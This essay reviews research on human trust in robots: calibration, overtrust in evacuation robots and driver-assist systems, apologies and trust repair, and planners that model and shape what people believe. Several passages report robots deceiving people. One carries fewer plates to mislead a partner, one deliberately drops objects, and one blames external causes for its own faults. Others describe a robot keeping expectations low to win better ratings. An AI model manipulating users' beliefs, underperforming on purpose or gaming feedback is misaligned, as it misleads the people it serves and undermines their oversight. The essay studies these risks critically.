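When a robot arm learns from a worker's ratings and from the times the worker stops it, any mistaken beliefs behind that feedback affect what it learns. A designer can also try to correct those beliefs by keeping the worker's trust close to what the arm can do. This requires measuring the gap between the worker's trust and the arm's abilities, which an ordinary trust questionnaire does not do.

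### Measuring the gap

Suppose the arm delivers 95% of metal brackets and 65% of soft tubes without dropping them, and handles equal numbers of each. The worker expects it to deliver 80% of both. Across all parts the worker is exactly right, but they expect 15 percentage points too little with brackets and 15 too much with tubes. A researcher can find such errors by averaging the size of the gap over tasks:

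calibration error = average of |expected success rate − actual success rate|

Here the error is 15 points, although the average expectation is perfect.

Researchers should also score reliance part by part, according to whether the arm would drop each one. Suppose the arm would drop 20 parts out of 100 if it carried them all. Two workers each let it carry 80 and fetch the other 20 by hand. The first ignores the type of part when choosing and leaves the arm 16 of the 20 it would drop, while the second leaves it only 4. They rely on the arm equally often, but the first sees four times as many drops. To score the parts fetched by hand, the researcher has to know whether the arm would have dropped them, which is much easier to find out in a simulation than at a real workbench.

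Ayoub, Kerr and Villing, in *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, separate a user's trust from the robot's trustworthiness. A trust questionnaire measures only trust. For example, in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), people solved six puzzles with a robot and rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled it was. After one faultless puzzle, the average rating was 6.66 out of 7. The robot then made a mistake in three of the next five puzzles. Participants had therefore given their highest ratings when they had seen the least of the robot's performance. Nobody can calculate how far off those ratings were, because a rating of 6.66 doesn't correspond to a specific success rate.

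### Following a robot that had already failed

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known demonstration of overtrust, an experiment at Georgia Tech. A robot first guided each of 26 people in an ordinary task, and half of them saw it navigate badly. When the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the area with artificial smoke minutes later, all 26 followed the robot.

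Only about 13 of the participants had seen the robot fail, so the result does not prove that everyone would follow a robot after seeing it fail. Even if one person in five would refuse, a group of 13 would contain no refusals about 5% of the time. But a recent failure evidently did not stop most people from following the robot.

The emergency itself seems to have mattered, since participants in other experiments without one did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to Computerworld (2016). People may have assumed that a robot in a burning building was there to lead them out, or they may have been too frightened to look for another way. In the second case, they relied on the robot without trusting it much, which would be just as dangerous if it went the wrong way.

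### Drivers who stop watching the road

Overtrust can also build up slowly, as people get used to a machine that nearly always works. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) is the newest month-long study of this in cars, although its data date from 2016 to 2019. Twenty-nine people near Boston each drove a Volvo for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers within the lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road.

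Cameras recorded when drivers used a phone, operated the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or handled objects. The table, from the longer account in *Rinse and repeat* (2024), gives the percentage of highway driving time drivers spent on these distractions. Groups A, B and C drove the cars at different times, with different versions of the software.

| Group | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
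|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 people) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 people) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 people) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted. That fits growing complacency, but the later figures come from only 1.6 hours of driving with the system. Group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. The rise was statistically significant in group B but not in group A, where only some individual behaviours rose significantly, such as driving with both hands off the wheel (from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time). Group A was also not a new sample, since *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) had first reported the pattern using an earlier version of its data.

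Some of the rise may have come from a change in who was using Pilot Assist. If cautious drivers tried it and gave it up, the later figures would mostly come from more relaxed drivers.

Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The researchers had recruited these drivers because they regularly drove on highways, and had emphasised the system's benefits when training them. Either of these differences, or the newer software, could explain why they relaxed immediately.

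Some drivers may watch the road more closely when they use partial automation. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* reports that drivers had a higher mental workload with the automation than without it. How this workload changed over six to eight weeks of practice depended on the kind of road.

Distraction doesn't prove overtrust. A driver who eats a sandwich while the car steers may be safer than one who eats while steering, and Reagan and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether partial automation makes drivers safer overall. But the driver still has to notice what the automation misses, and can't do that while looking at a phone.

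### A theory of calibration over a robot's working life

Most ways of correcting trust apply to a single moment, such as the minute after a failure. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) describes how calibration might work over the whole life of a team. Applied to the bench, the process is roughly as follows.

1. The worker and the arm begin with a work agreement, such as that the arm fetches parts and the worker handles anything sharp.
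2. Their dealings build up or use up "relationship equity", an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill there is between them. Smooth deliveries add to it and dropped parts reduce it.
3. This history colours how the worker sees the arm, and so how much they trust it with the next task.
4. If the worker trusts the arm too much, it dampens their trust, for example by warning them before a part it often drops. If they trust it too little, it tries to repair their trust, for example by explaining what went wrong.
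5. They adjust the work agreement to suit, and the process continues.

The theory treats overtrust as just as serious a problem as undertrust, unlike much of the research on trust repair. It also explains why a robot dropping one part might end a new partnership but hardly affect an old one.

However, goodwill is not evidence of ability, and a worker with years of it may excuse drops that should have prompted the repair of a worn gripper. The fourth step also requires the arm to have accurate estimates of its own reliability and the worker's trust. Existing models often estimate trust poorly, and an arm that overestimated it could dampen trust that was already too low.

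### Showing confidence and explaining behaviour

If the arm showed low confidence before each tube and high confidence before each bracket, the worker would not need to remember which parts it handles well. If the arm carried 100 of each, it would drop about 5 brackets and 35 tubes. A worker who relied on the display could fetch the tubes by hand and see only the 5 dropped brackets.

Desai and colleagues compared operators with and without such a display. The display changed when operators took over from the robot but not how much they trusted it. This could be good for calibration, because reliance can become more accurate from task to task while general trust stays the same, as long as people take over at the right moments.

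A confidence display is useful only if it is accurate. If the arm showed 90% for every part, the worker would have no reason to treat tubes differently and might come to trust the arm even more with them. An arm that cannot detect a failed grasp will also show high confidence while it carries nothing.

Explanations can give people more information about why something happened and whether it is likely to happen again. But people have to take them in, and the hospital ward staff rarely asked for them. The form of an explanation can also affect trust. Ayoub and colleagues cite a study of a robot opening a bottle, in which a display combining the robot's planned actions with its force readings raised trust most and a text summary raised it least. They don't say which form helped people predict the robot better.

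The content of an explanation can be hard to separate from a promise. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that delivered to the wrong room gave either a short or a long explanation. The short one said it had mixed up the room numbers. The long one said a smudge on its cameras had confused it, and that a staff member had cleaned the lens so the mistake would not happen again. If people trust a robot more after the long message, they may be responding to the detail, the promise or the news that someone has fixed the fault. Of these, only the news of the repair is a good reason to expect better deliveries, provided it is true.

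An explanation can restore trust without being accurate. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions and then gave different reasons for doing so. Blaming external factors repaired trust best. If designers chose a robot's explanations by how much trust they restored, the robot might learn to blame the floor when its own wheels were faulty.

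### Warning people who rely too much

Tesla's Autopilot warns drivers who appear to be relying on it too much. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, describes how the warnings worked at the time of the study. A sensor in the steering wheel detected whether the driver was turning it slightly. If not, the car showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message. The alarms then escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

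Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, but the rate of escalations fell by 64% because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a warning escalated.

The warnings clearly changed the behaviour that the sensor measured, which was turning the wheel, but the drivers had not learned to watch the road. As the month went on, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often during the warnings and in the ten seconds before and after them. The fall in escalations is less certain than it sounds, since there were only 72 in all and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts.

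About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. A driver who gets many of these warnings might reasonably conclude that they have little to do with danger. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would measure attention more directly, but drivers could presumably learn to glance up on cue too.

The second update to the Volvos in the four-week study made their hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent, with a red icon and escalating tones. Group C, the only group to drive with these warnings, took both hands off the wheel for an average of 3.8 seconds at a time in the second fortnight with Pilot Assist, compared with 11.1 seconds in group A. Group C was also the most distracted group. The warnings may have shortened the time drivers kept their hands off the wheel without making them more attentive, but the groups differed in too many other ways to be sure.

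### What an apology restores

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested what happens when a robot admits a mistake. Their one-armed robot took turns with each of 54 people to place puzzle pieces, and failed once in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or carried on with an empty gripper after failing to pick a piece up. Each person saw it respond in three ways:

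- It carried on as if nothing had happened.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any fixes needed.
- It named the mistake and apologised, and if it had misplaced or missed a piece, it put this right.

After the robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it gave either kind of apology than if it ignored the mistake. Trust did not differ significantly between the two apologies, even though only one came with a correction. After a freeze, the robot's response made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the robot had already started moving again and there was nothing left to fix.

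Some of this extra trust was justified. A robot that detects an empty gripper is more useful than one that mimes placing a piece, and even the vague apology gave people a reason to check. But all the versions made the same mistakes equally often, so anyone who expected fewer mistakes from the apologetic robot would have been wrong.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an apology may improve people's view of how a robot communicates more than their view of its competence. Thirty people had a four-legged robot deliver bricks for a small wall and count the bricks left in storage. When it failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People then regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery came from the questions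 about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly.

Trust can also recover fully after a mistake. In Guo's master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), people worked on a building task with either a human or a robot partner. The partner made a mistake, then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to improve. Trust in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust in the human did not. However, trust in the robot had started lower and fallen less, so there was less to regain.

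Robots' attempts to repair broken trust have a small effect overall. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared a repair attempt with no attempt, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood described the overall effect as too small to matter in practice.

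### When the robot keeps failing

Apologies probably become less effective when a robot keeps repeating the same mistake. In Esterwood and Robert (2023), *Three Strikes and you are out!*, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the third mistake, none of the four had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). The pace of the experiment may be partly responsible. *When Robots Say No* points out that trust may not have time to recover between closely spaced mistakes.

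In one study that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. In another, a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. The extra loss seems fair, since a broken promise is evidence about the robot's future promises as well as its ability to do the task. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also warns against overcommitment.

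Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between 18 people who saw a robot make the same mistake three times and 36 who saw it make three different ones. Different mistakes might be expected to damage trust more, because people cannot learn what to watch for. People who saw different mistakes did rate the robot as less intelligent after the second one, but not after the third.

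A failed attempt to repair trust may be the right outcome for calibration, though researchers usually count it as a disappointment. Suppose the worker's trust in the arm is equivalent to having seen it deliver 19 parts out of 20, or 95%. If the arm then drops three of the next ten, the worker's expectation should fall to 26 out of 30, or 87%. An apology that restored it to 95% would leave the worker overtrusting the arm, unless something had changed. For example, 95% might be correct again if a technician had replaced a worn gripper in the meantime.

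The repair experiments described here measured whether trust went up, so they cannot show whether it matched what the robot could do. A better test would use two robots that fail and apologise in the same way, but fix the fault in only one. People would then forecast how many of the next 50 parts each robot will drop. A repair message that supports calibration would lead people to forecast fewer drops for the fixed robot without changing their forecast for the other.

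Too little trust repair is also a problem. Esterwood warns that a robot may improve after its mistakes but never get the chance to show it, because people have started to work around it. An honest message that the gripper is new could at least persuade the worker to let the arm try a few cheap parts.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that teams should aim for sufficient trust, an approach they call "satisficing". They focus mainly on search and rescue, where the trust a task requires can change within minutes. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little trust to work on its own, but an unreliable drone near civilians needs more trust than it can earn.

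The required level follows from what is at stake. If letting the arm carry a part saves the worker 2 seconds and a drop costs c seconds, relying on it pays off when

chance of success > 1 − 2 ÷ c

Letting the arm carry a plastic cap is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time, since a dropped cap takes 10 seconds to pick up and clean. For a glass part, whose loss wastes 200 seconds, the arm needs to succeed more than 99% of the time. A worker who correctly expects a 95% success rate should therefore let it carry the cap but not the glass, whatever apology or explanation it offers.

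Besides raising or dampening trust, Webb and Hunt propose lowering the trust that a task requires. The robot can hand a decision to a person, or a person can steer it through the difficult part. They also want robots to act before anything has obviously gone wrong. They argue that trust drifts as a robot moves further away or people lose track of what it is doing. They accept that trust also changes suddenly after events like a mistake or an apology, which some theorists, such as Wildman and colleagues, emphasise.

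The researchers propose detecting this drift from people's behaviour, because questionnaires would be unwelcome in the middle of a rescue. In an earlier experiment by their group, 22 people each searched a large room with two rovers. Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the rover they used most. The researchers deliberately interrupted communications in some runs, after which one participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." How closely the movements match might give early warning of a problem, but one small study is not enough to establish that it reflects trust rather than, say, the layout of the room.

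A supporter of calibration could reply that trust can be high enough for cooperation and still not match what the robot can do. If a rescue needs 90% trust and the robot succeeds 80% of the time, raising people's trust to 90% would let the mission go ahead but put them in danger. Webb and Hunt partly answer this objection by including trust dampening and human control. Their approach is safe only if the team checks what the robot can do before deciding what to do about trust, as in these examples for a task that requires 90% trust.

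| Robot's success rate | What people expect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | Raise trust, for example with a demonstration |
| 80% | 80% | Leave trust alone and give people more control |
| 80% | 95% | Dampen trust and give people more control |
| 99% | 95% | Nothing, although trust is slightly too low |

In the last row, sufficient trust is the more practical aim, because closing the remaining gap would take effort without changing anyone's decision.

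### When an update changes the robot overnight

All of this becomes harder if the robot changes. Suppose the worker has learned to leave brackets to the arm and carry the tubes themselves, without ever dropping one. An overnight software update raises the arm's success rate with tubes from 65% to 96% but lowers it with brackets from 95% to 88%. The arm's average success rate rises from 80% to 92%, but if the worker keeps to the old division of labour, the share of parts that arrive safely falls from 97.5% to 94%.

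Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with AI systems that advise people, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They found that a more accurate version could reduce a team's performance if it made new mistakes in cases where people had learned to rely on the old one. They proposed that developers measure an update's compatibility as well as its accuracy:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

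The arm's new software could score at most 88 ÷ 95, or 93%, for brackets. A developer can train a new version to score higher on this measure, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

Cars already change in this way. During the four-week study, a dealership installed two updates on the Volvos without a request from the researchers and gave little written explanation of the changes. After the first update, one researcher took a test drive and found that the steering now stayed on where it used to drop out, such as in tunnels, curves and exits without lane markings. An owner who had learned to take the wheel at every tunnel would have had to discover this alone.

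The study cannot show how such an owner would react, because each driver used only one version of the software. Reagan told IIHS that the researchers could not say whether the differences between the groups came from the updates. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same drivers, before and after an update, where they expect the steering to drop out.

An update that only improves a system can still leave people's trust out of line with what the system can do. A driver whose car hands control back at every tunnel gets regular practice at taking over and is reminded that the system has limits. After an update that fixes the tunnel problem, the same driver may go weeks without that practice or those reminders, then reach roadworks that the new version handles no better than the old one did.

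## Robots that plan for a partner whose view of them changes

Most robots are not designed to account for how their behaviour changes people's view of them. Just after a software update, for example, a car steers through a tunnel the same way whether or not its owner expects it to. Some researchers have built robots that predict how each action will change a person's view of them, and choose actions partly for that effect.

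1. The arm's planner keeps a description of the situation, such as where the parts and the worker's hands are. The designers add the worker's trust, or some other belief about the arm, to this description.
2. The arm cannot observe the belief, so it estimates it from what the worker does, as OPTIMo does by watching when a supervisor takes over.
3. A model, such as the Beta model of trust, predicts how each outcome will change the belief.
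4. The planner compares whole sequences of actions, counting how each would affect the worker's belief and therefore what the worker does later.

This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Estimating trust requires only the second and third steps. With the fourth step, the arm can choose an action that gives a worse result now in order to have a better-informed or more willing partner later.

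### Failing early and starting with the easy objects

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues had people clear a table with a robot arm three times. People did not know that the arm would knock a bin of cups off the table when it reached for the nearer of two bottles, or that it could not lift the farther bottle while that bottle was full of water. The accompanying table shows how many objects would end up in the bins in one round.

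| What the arm does | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers assumed partial adaptation, in which people learn only about the action they have just seen, with a 90% chance of learning each time. An arm that tries to pick up both bottles in every round should then score 0, 3.6 and 3.96, for a total of about 7.6. Picking up only the near bottle would score about 6.8, and doing nothing would score 6. The arm therefore does best to try for both bottles from the start and let the person see it fail. If there were only two rounds, too few would remain after the failure to make up for it, and the arm would do better to stay still.

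A comparison arm assumed that people who learned from one failure would learn all of the arm's limits. It started with the near bottle and then tried both, but six of the ten people in one group had not realised they needed to empty the far one. Across 60 participants, teams whose arm assumed partial adaptation scored 42% higher when the arm had to infer what people had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter asked people what they had learned. The experimenter also told people when the arm had failed to lift the bottle and explained how torque works, so they did not learn from the arm's behaviour alone.

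*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats a person's trust in the robot as the hidden belief. The robot cleared three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and people could step in and move any object themselves. Letting the robot move the glass earned 3 points if it succeeded and lost 9 if it failed, while stepping in earned 0. Someone who thinks the robot has a 75% chance of success expects to average 0 points either way, so the model predicts that they will step in half the time. At 90%, the prediction falls to about 14% of the time. Dropping a bottle loses no points, so even a distrustful person has little reason to step in when the robot reaches for one.

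The planner moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass. In an online study with 201 people, participants stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can when the robot planned for trust. With a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 71% and 100%. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the benefit seems to have come from moving the glass after trust had risen. A model that used trust to predict when people would step in fitted the earlier training data only slightly better than one that did not, even though it had more adjustable parameters.

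The robot never failed in these experiments, so the rise in trust was justified. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time and could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to test the simulated person's trust. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. The researchers did not test this strategy with people. Their arm could not speak, and a robot that could show low confidence before reaching for the glass might get the same result without dropping anything.

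### Misleading people and teaching them

In both table-clearing studies, the robot and the person had the same goal. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) examines what happens when their goals differ. It defines trust as a person's assumption that a robot's actions are not meant to influence them. In the paper's example, a person and a robot both aim to get plates onto a table, but each also aims to leave the carrying to the other. If the person knows how little effort carrying takes the robot, the robot carries two plates on each of two turns. If the person has to work this out from the robot's actions, the robot brings one plate and then stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates.

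The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while the person's falls from 4 to 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. Although nobody programmed the robot to deceive, it did so because it had its own goal and a model of how people learn.

In a user study, 10 people balanced a pendulum on a screen with a virtual robot. One version of the robot always helped, while the other pushed the pendulum off balance at the start to get people more involved. With the second version, people controlled the pendulum for more of the time, but it stayed upright for less. Although this robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright, people agreed less that it was (3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the helpful version). Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well. The robot's strategy misled people without making them feel less sure, whereas staff on the hospital ward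 became overconfident through ordinary use of the robot.

The same kind of planning can correct a person's mistaken belief about a robot. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the movements of 12 people learning to steer a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, rather than assuming a particular rule for how people learn. The arm drifted to one side, so they had to learn to compensate. The researchers then had the arm mix its own movements equally with each person's, to teach them about the drift quickly while interfering as little as possible. The arm did this by exaggerating the drift at first.

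Ten new participants made better steering movements with this help than when they learned alone. They did not feel that they had improved more or understood the arm better, perhaps because they had only three attempts of about a minute each. The researchers could not measure the participants' mental models, so the better steering is only indirect evidence that those models improved.

### What people do with a robot that always gives way

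Autonomous cars can become less effective as people learn about them. Many of their controllers assume that a driver will always slow down when the car pulls in front of them. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), people learned to ignore robots with such controllers within 12 encounters.

The researchers then had 11 people cross a drone's path 25 times with each of two controllers. One made the drone back off whenever the person came within a fixed distance. The other switched unpredictably between a longer and a shorter distance, and with it the drone spent significantly less time backing off. With the fixed distance, the drone backed off for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, as it would if people had learned to exploit it, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

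In a driving simulator, 20 people met an autonomous car 30 times in each of two settings. When the car used a planner that modelled how drivers adapt, it kept slowing them down or making them give way. Adding random noise to an older controller's movements did not have the same lasting effect, so to keep influencing drivers, the car apparently has to be unpredictable about something that matters to them, such as whether it will yield. Drivers also rated the car as harder to predict when it used the new planner.

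Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, argue that roads can become more dangerous when drivers exploit the caution of autonomous cars. They proved that if the cars always give way, drivers who behave as their model assumes will eventually all drive aggressively. In one simulated case, the risk was 0.078% when both vehicles drove cautiously and 0.109% when one drove aggressively. The cars' constant caution would therefore lead to about 40% more risk than if drivers had remained cautious too.

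In two of the four types of encounter that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the risk was lowest when one vehicle drove aggressively and the other gave way. Slowing down in fast traffic, for example, can itself cause a crash. Their model assumes that drivers pursue their own short-term reward and ignore the crash risk, and they did not test it on real drivers.

### How BAIT tracks what a driver believes

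*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The controller is designed to keep the driver from exploiting the car while losing less of the driver's trust than an unpredictable car would.

BAIT describes the driver with two hidden variables. The slow variable, φ, is the driver's belief about the car, from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will give way). This belief changes gradually and carries over from one merge to the next. The fast variable is the driver's current strategy, or how much they care about making progress compared with avoiding a collision, and it can change within seconds. A driver who expects the car to give way tends to drive more aggressively.

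The controller has to infer both from the driver's steering and speed, which is difficult because the same action can have different causes. A driver who speeds up may expect the car to give way, or may just be in a hurry. BAIT therefore uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. It has 20 guesses about the belief, each with its own 50 guesses about the strategy. At each one-second step, the filter does the following:

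- It changes the belief guesses slightly, and moves each strategy guess halfway towards the strategy that its belief would lead to, with some random variation.
- It checks how well each strategy guess explains the driver's last five actions, counting recent actions more heavily.
- It gives more weight to belief guesses whose strategies explained those actions well. When the vehicles are close and the car is ahead, it also considers how the car has just behaved.

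This last piece of evidence relies on the assumption that a driver who sees the car push into a small gap will expect it to do so again. The filter keeps an estimate of how strongly the driver expects the car to yield, and moves it a quarter of the way towards the value suggested by the car's latest movement. If the estimate is 0.80 and an assertive movement suggests 0.20, the new estimate is 0.65.

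### The weight between influence and trust

BAIT then considers 100 possible sequences of movements over the next five seconds and predicts how the driver would react to each. It effectively excludes any sequence with too high a predicted cost for the task, which includes the risk of a collision. It scores the others by their effect on the driver's belief:

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

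influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

Here β is the weight given to influence, from 0 to 1, and H is the driver's uncertainty about whether the car will yield. H is 1 when φ is 0.5 and 0 when the driver is certain either way. The table shows the costs for three beliefs, with H calculated as the entropy of a yes-or-no question.

| What the driver believes | φ | H | Influence cost | Trust cost |
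|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car will probably push in | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| It could do either | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will probably give way | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

When β is 1, the controller tries to keep the driver unsure whether the car will yield, because an unsure driver is expected to be more careful. When β is 0, it tries to make the driver confident that the car will yield. The trust cost therefore mainly measures how predictable the car is, which is a narrower concept than trust.

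The weight could take any value from 0 to 1, but the adaptive version of BAIT uses only 0 and 1. It switches to influence if fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded or if the estimated φ is above 0.7, and otherwise returns to trust. It switches only between merges.

### Thirty drivers and twenty merges with each controller

Mun and colleagues tested three versions with 30 people, who drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person faced 20 merges in a row with each version, and the order of the versions was balanced. People rated statements about each version from 1 to 7. The table shows the median ratings.

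| | Predictable, yielding car | Unpredictable car | Car that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that it would behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers exploited the yielding car more as the merges went on, getting further along the lane. Practice with the simulator probably does not explain this, because the order was balanced and the other two cars kept drivers' progress lower throughout. The switching car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one (no significant difference, p = 0.811).

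The switching car also earned significantly more trust than the unpredictable one (p = 0.013), but its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. Drivers were significantly less comfortable with it than with the yielding car and found it harder to anticipate (a median of 4, compared with 6). Switching restored some of the trust lost through unpredictability, but drivers were as tense as with the unpredictable car.

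The drivers who exploited the yielding car had apparently learned, correctly, that it would yield. Their trust was well calibrated by the usual standard, but it made the car worse at merging. People's accurate beliefs about a robot help it when both sides want the same outcome, as in the table-clearing experiments, but can hinder it when two vehicles compete for the same gap.

Mun and colleagues did not directly measure what drivers believed. To check the filter, they calculated a likely belief and strategy for each moment from the recordings and compared these with the filter's estimates. The two agreed closely, but this does not show that the estimates were right, because both calculations used many of the same assumptions, including the rule about how drivers learn from the car's movements. Asking drivers before some merges whether they expected the car to give way would have tested the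 estimates more directly.

The 20 merges also took place one after another, so the study does not show what drivers would expect of the car a week later. The researchers also ran the adaptive controller on a real vehicle, which merged successfully in front of a human-driven one over ten encounters. This test shows that the controller is fast enough for a real vehicle, but not how trust would develop on public roads.

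### Should a robot shape what people believe about it?

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues argue in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (2026) that robots cannot avoid influencing people. Even a robot that stands and waits may lose someone's trust. They therefore propose that designers model this influence explicitly so that they can limit it. If designers ignore it, a robot may still learn to manipulate people to increase its reward, and nothing in its design would detect the manipulation.

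There are also practical arguments for robots influencing people. Tian and colleagues' robot arm helped people steer better, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a car that discourages aggressive driving could make the road safer for everyone. Losey and Sadigh point to rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave a patient with too little to do. A robot that gets the patient more involved might serve them better than one that does everything they expect.

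These methods are risky because a robot can also use them for its own ends. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that can change someone's mental state for the better can also change it for the worse, which they call "influential inseparability." The plate-carrying robot started misleading the person when its goal differed only slightly from theirs. Sagheb and colleagues also warn of side effects, such as drivers becoming more aggressive because autonomous cars keep merging in front of them.

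One way to judge these methods is by whether an action makes a person's belief more accurate or just more useful to the robot. The table applies this test to the robots described above.

| What the robot does | Effect on the accuracy of the person's belief | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to lift a full bottle (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | More accurate | Both |
| Moves bottles before the glass (Chen and colleagues) | More accurate, since the robot is reliable | Both |
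| Drops bottles on purpose (Chen and colleagues) | More accurate about the glass, less accurate about the bottles | Both |
| Exaggerates its drift (Tian and colleagues) | Probably more accurate by the end | The person |
| Carries one plate (Losey and Sadigh) | Less accurate | The robot |
| Varies whether it gives way (Mun and colleagues) | Less certain, but not necessarily less accurate | The robot, and possibly other road users |

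The case for making beliefs more accurate is fairly strong. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a planner that helped people and robots form correct beliefs about each other's intentions and capabilities improved team performance and trust. Whether robots should go further is less clear. Tsoi and colleagues say that robots that shape a person's mental state should do more than match expectations to reality, and that a robot might aim to exceed low expectations so that the person is pleasantly surprised.

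This could give a robot an incentive to keep expectations low. Tsoi and colleagues note that people often prefer performance that improves over time, even when the total output is the same. An arm rewarded for the worker's satisfaction might therefore start out slower than necessary and speed up later. If it also learned from the worker's ratings, its pacing would influence the data it learns from, and the ratings could rise even if its abilities didn't improve.

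Designing a robot to act in a person's interest does not fully solve the problem, because the robot may be wrong about what is best. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person steers a robot arm towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has enough room. The robot guides the arm so that the person comes to prefer that tray. This helps if the robot's sensors are correct, but if they are wrong, the robot will lead the person to the wrong tray. If the robot instead pointed out which trays were full, the person could check.

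Rewarding a robot for being trusted is another possible safeguard. Guo and colleagues note that a robot which maximises only its task reward may manipulate its partner and lose their trust. They add a reward for each change in trust:

trust reward = γ × Φ(trust after) − Φ(trust before)

Φ is a score that the designer gives to each level of trust, and γ discounts later rewards, as before. When the robot adds up these discounted rewards over a mission, the scores for all the steps in between cancel out, leaving only those for trust at the start and end. The robot therefore cannot gain extra reward by repeatedly damaging and repairing trust. The designer can also choose Φ so that the loss in task performance stays below a set limit. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, adding this reward increased trust with little loss in task performance. However, the reward depends on how much the person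 trusts the robot, not on whether that trust is justified, so it does not by itself prevent overtrust.

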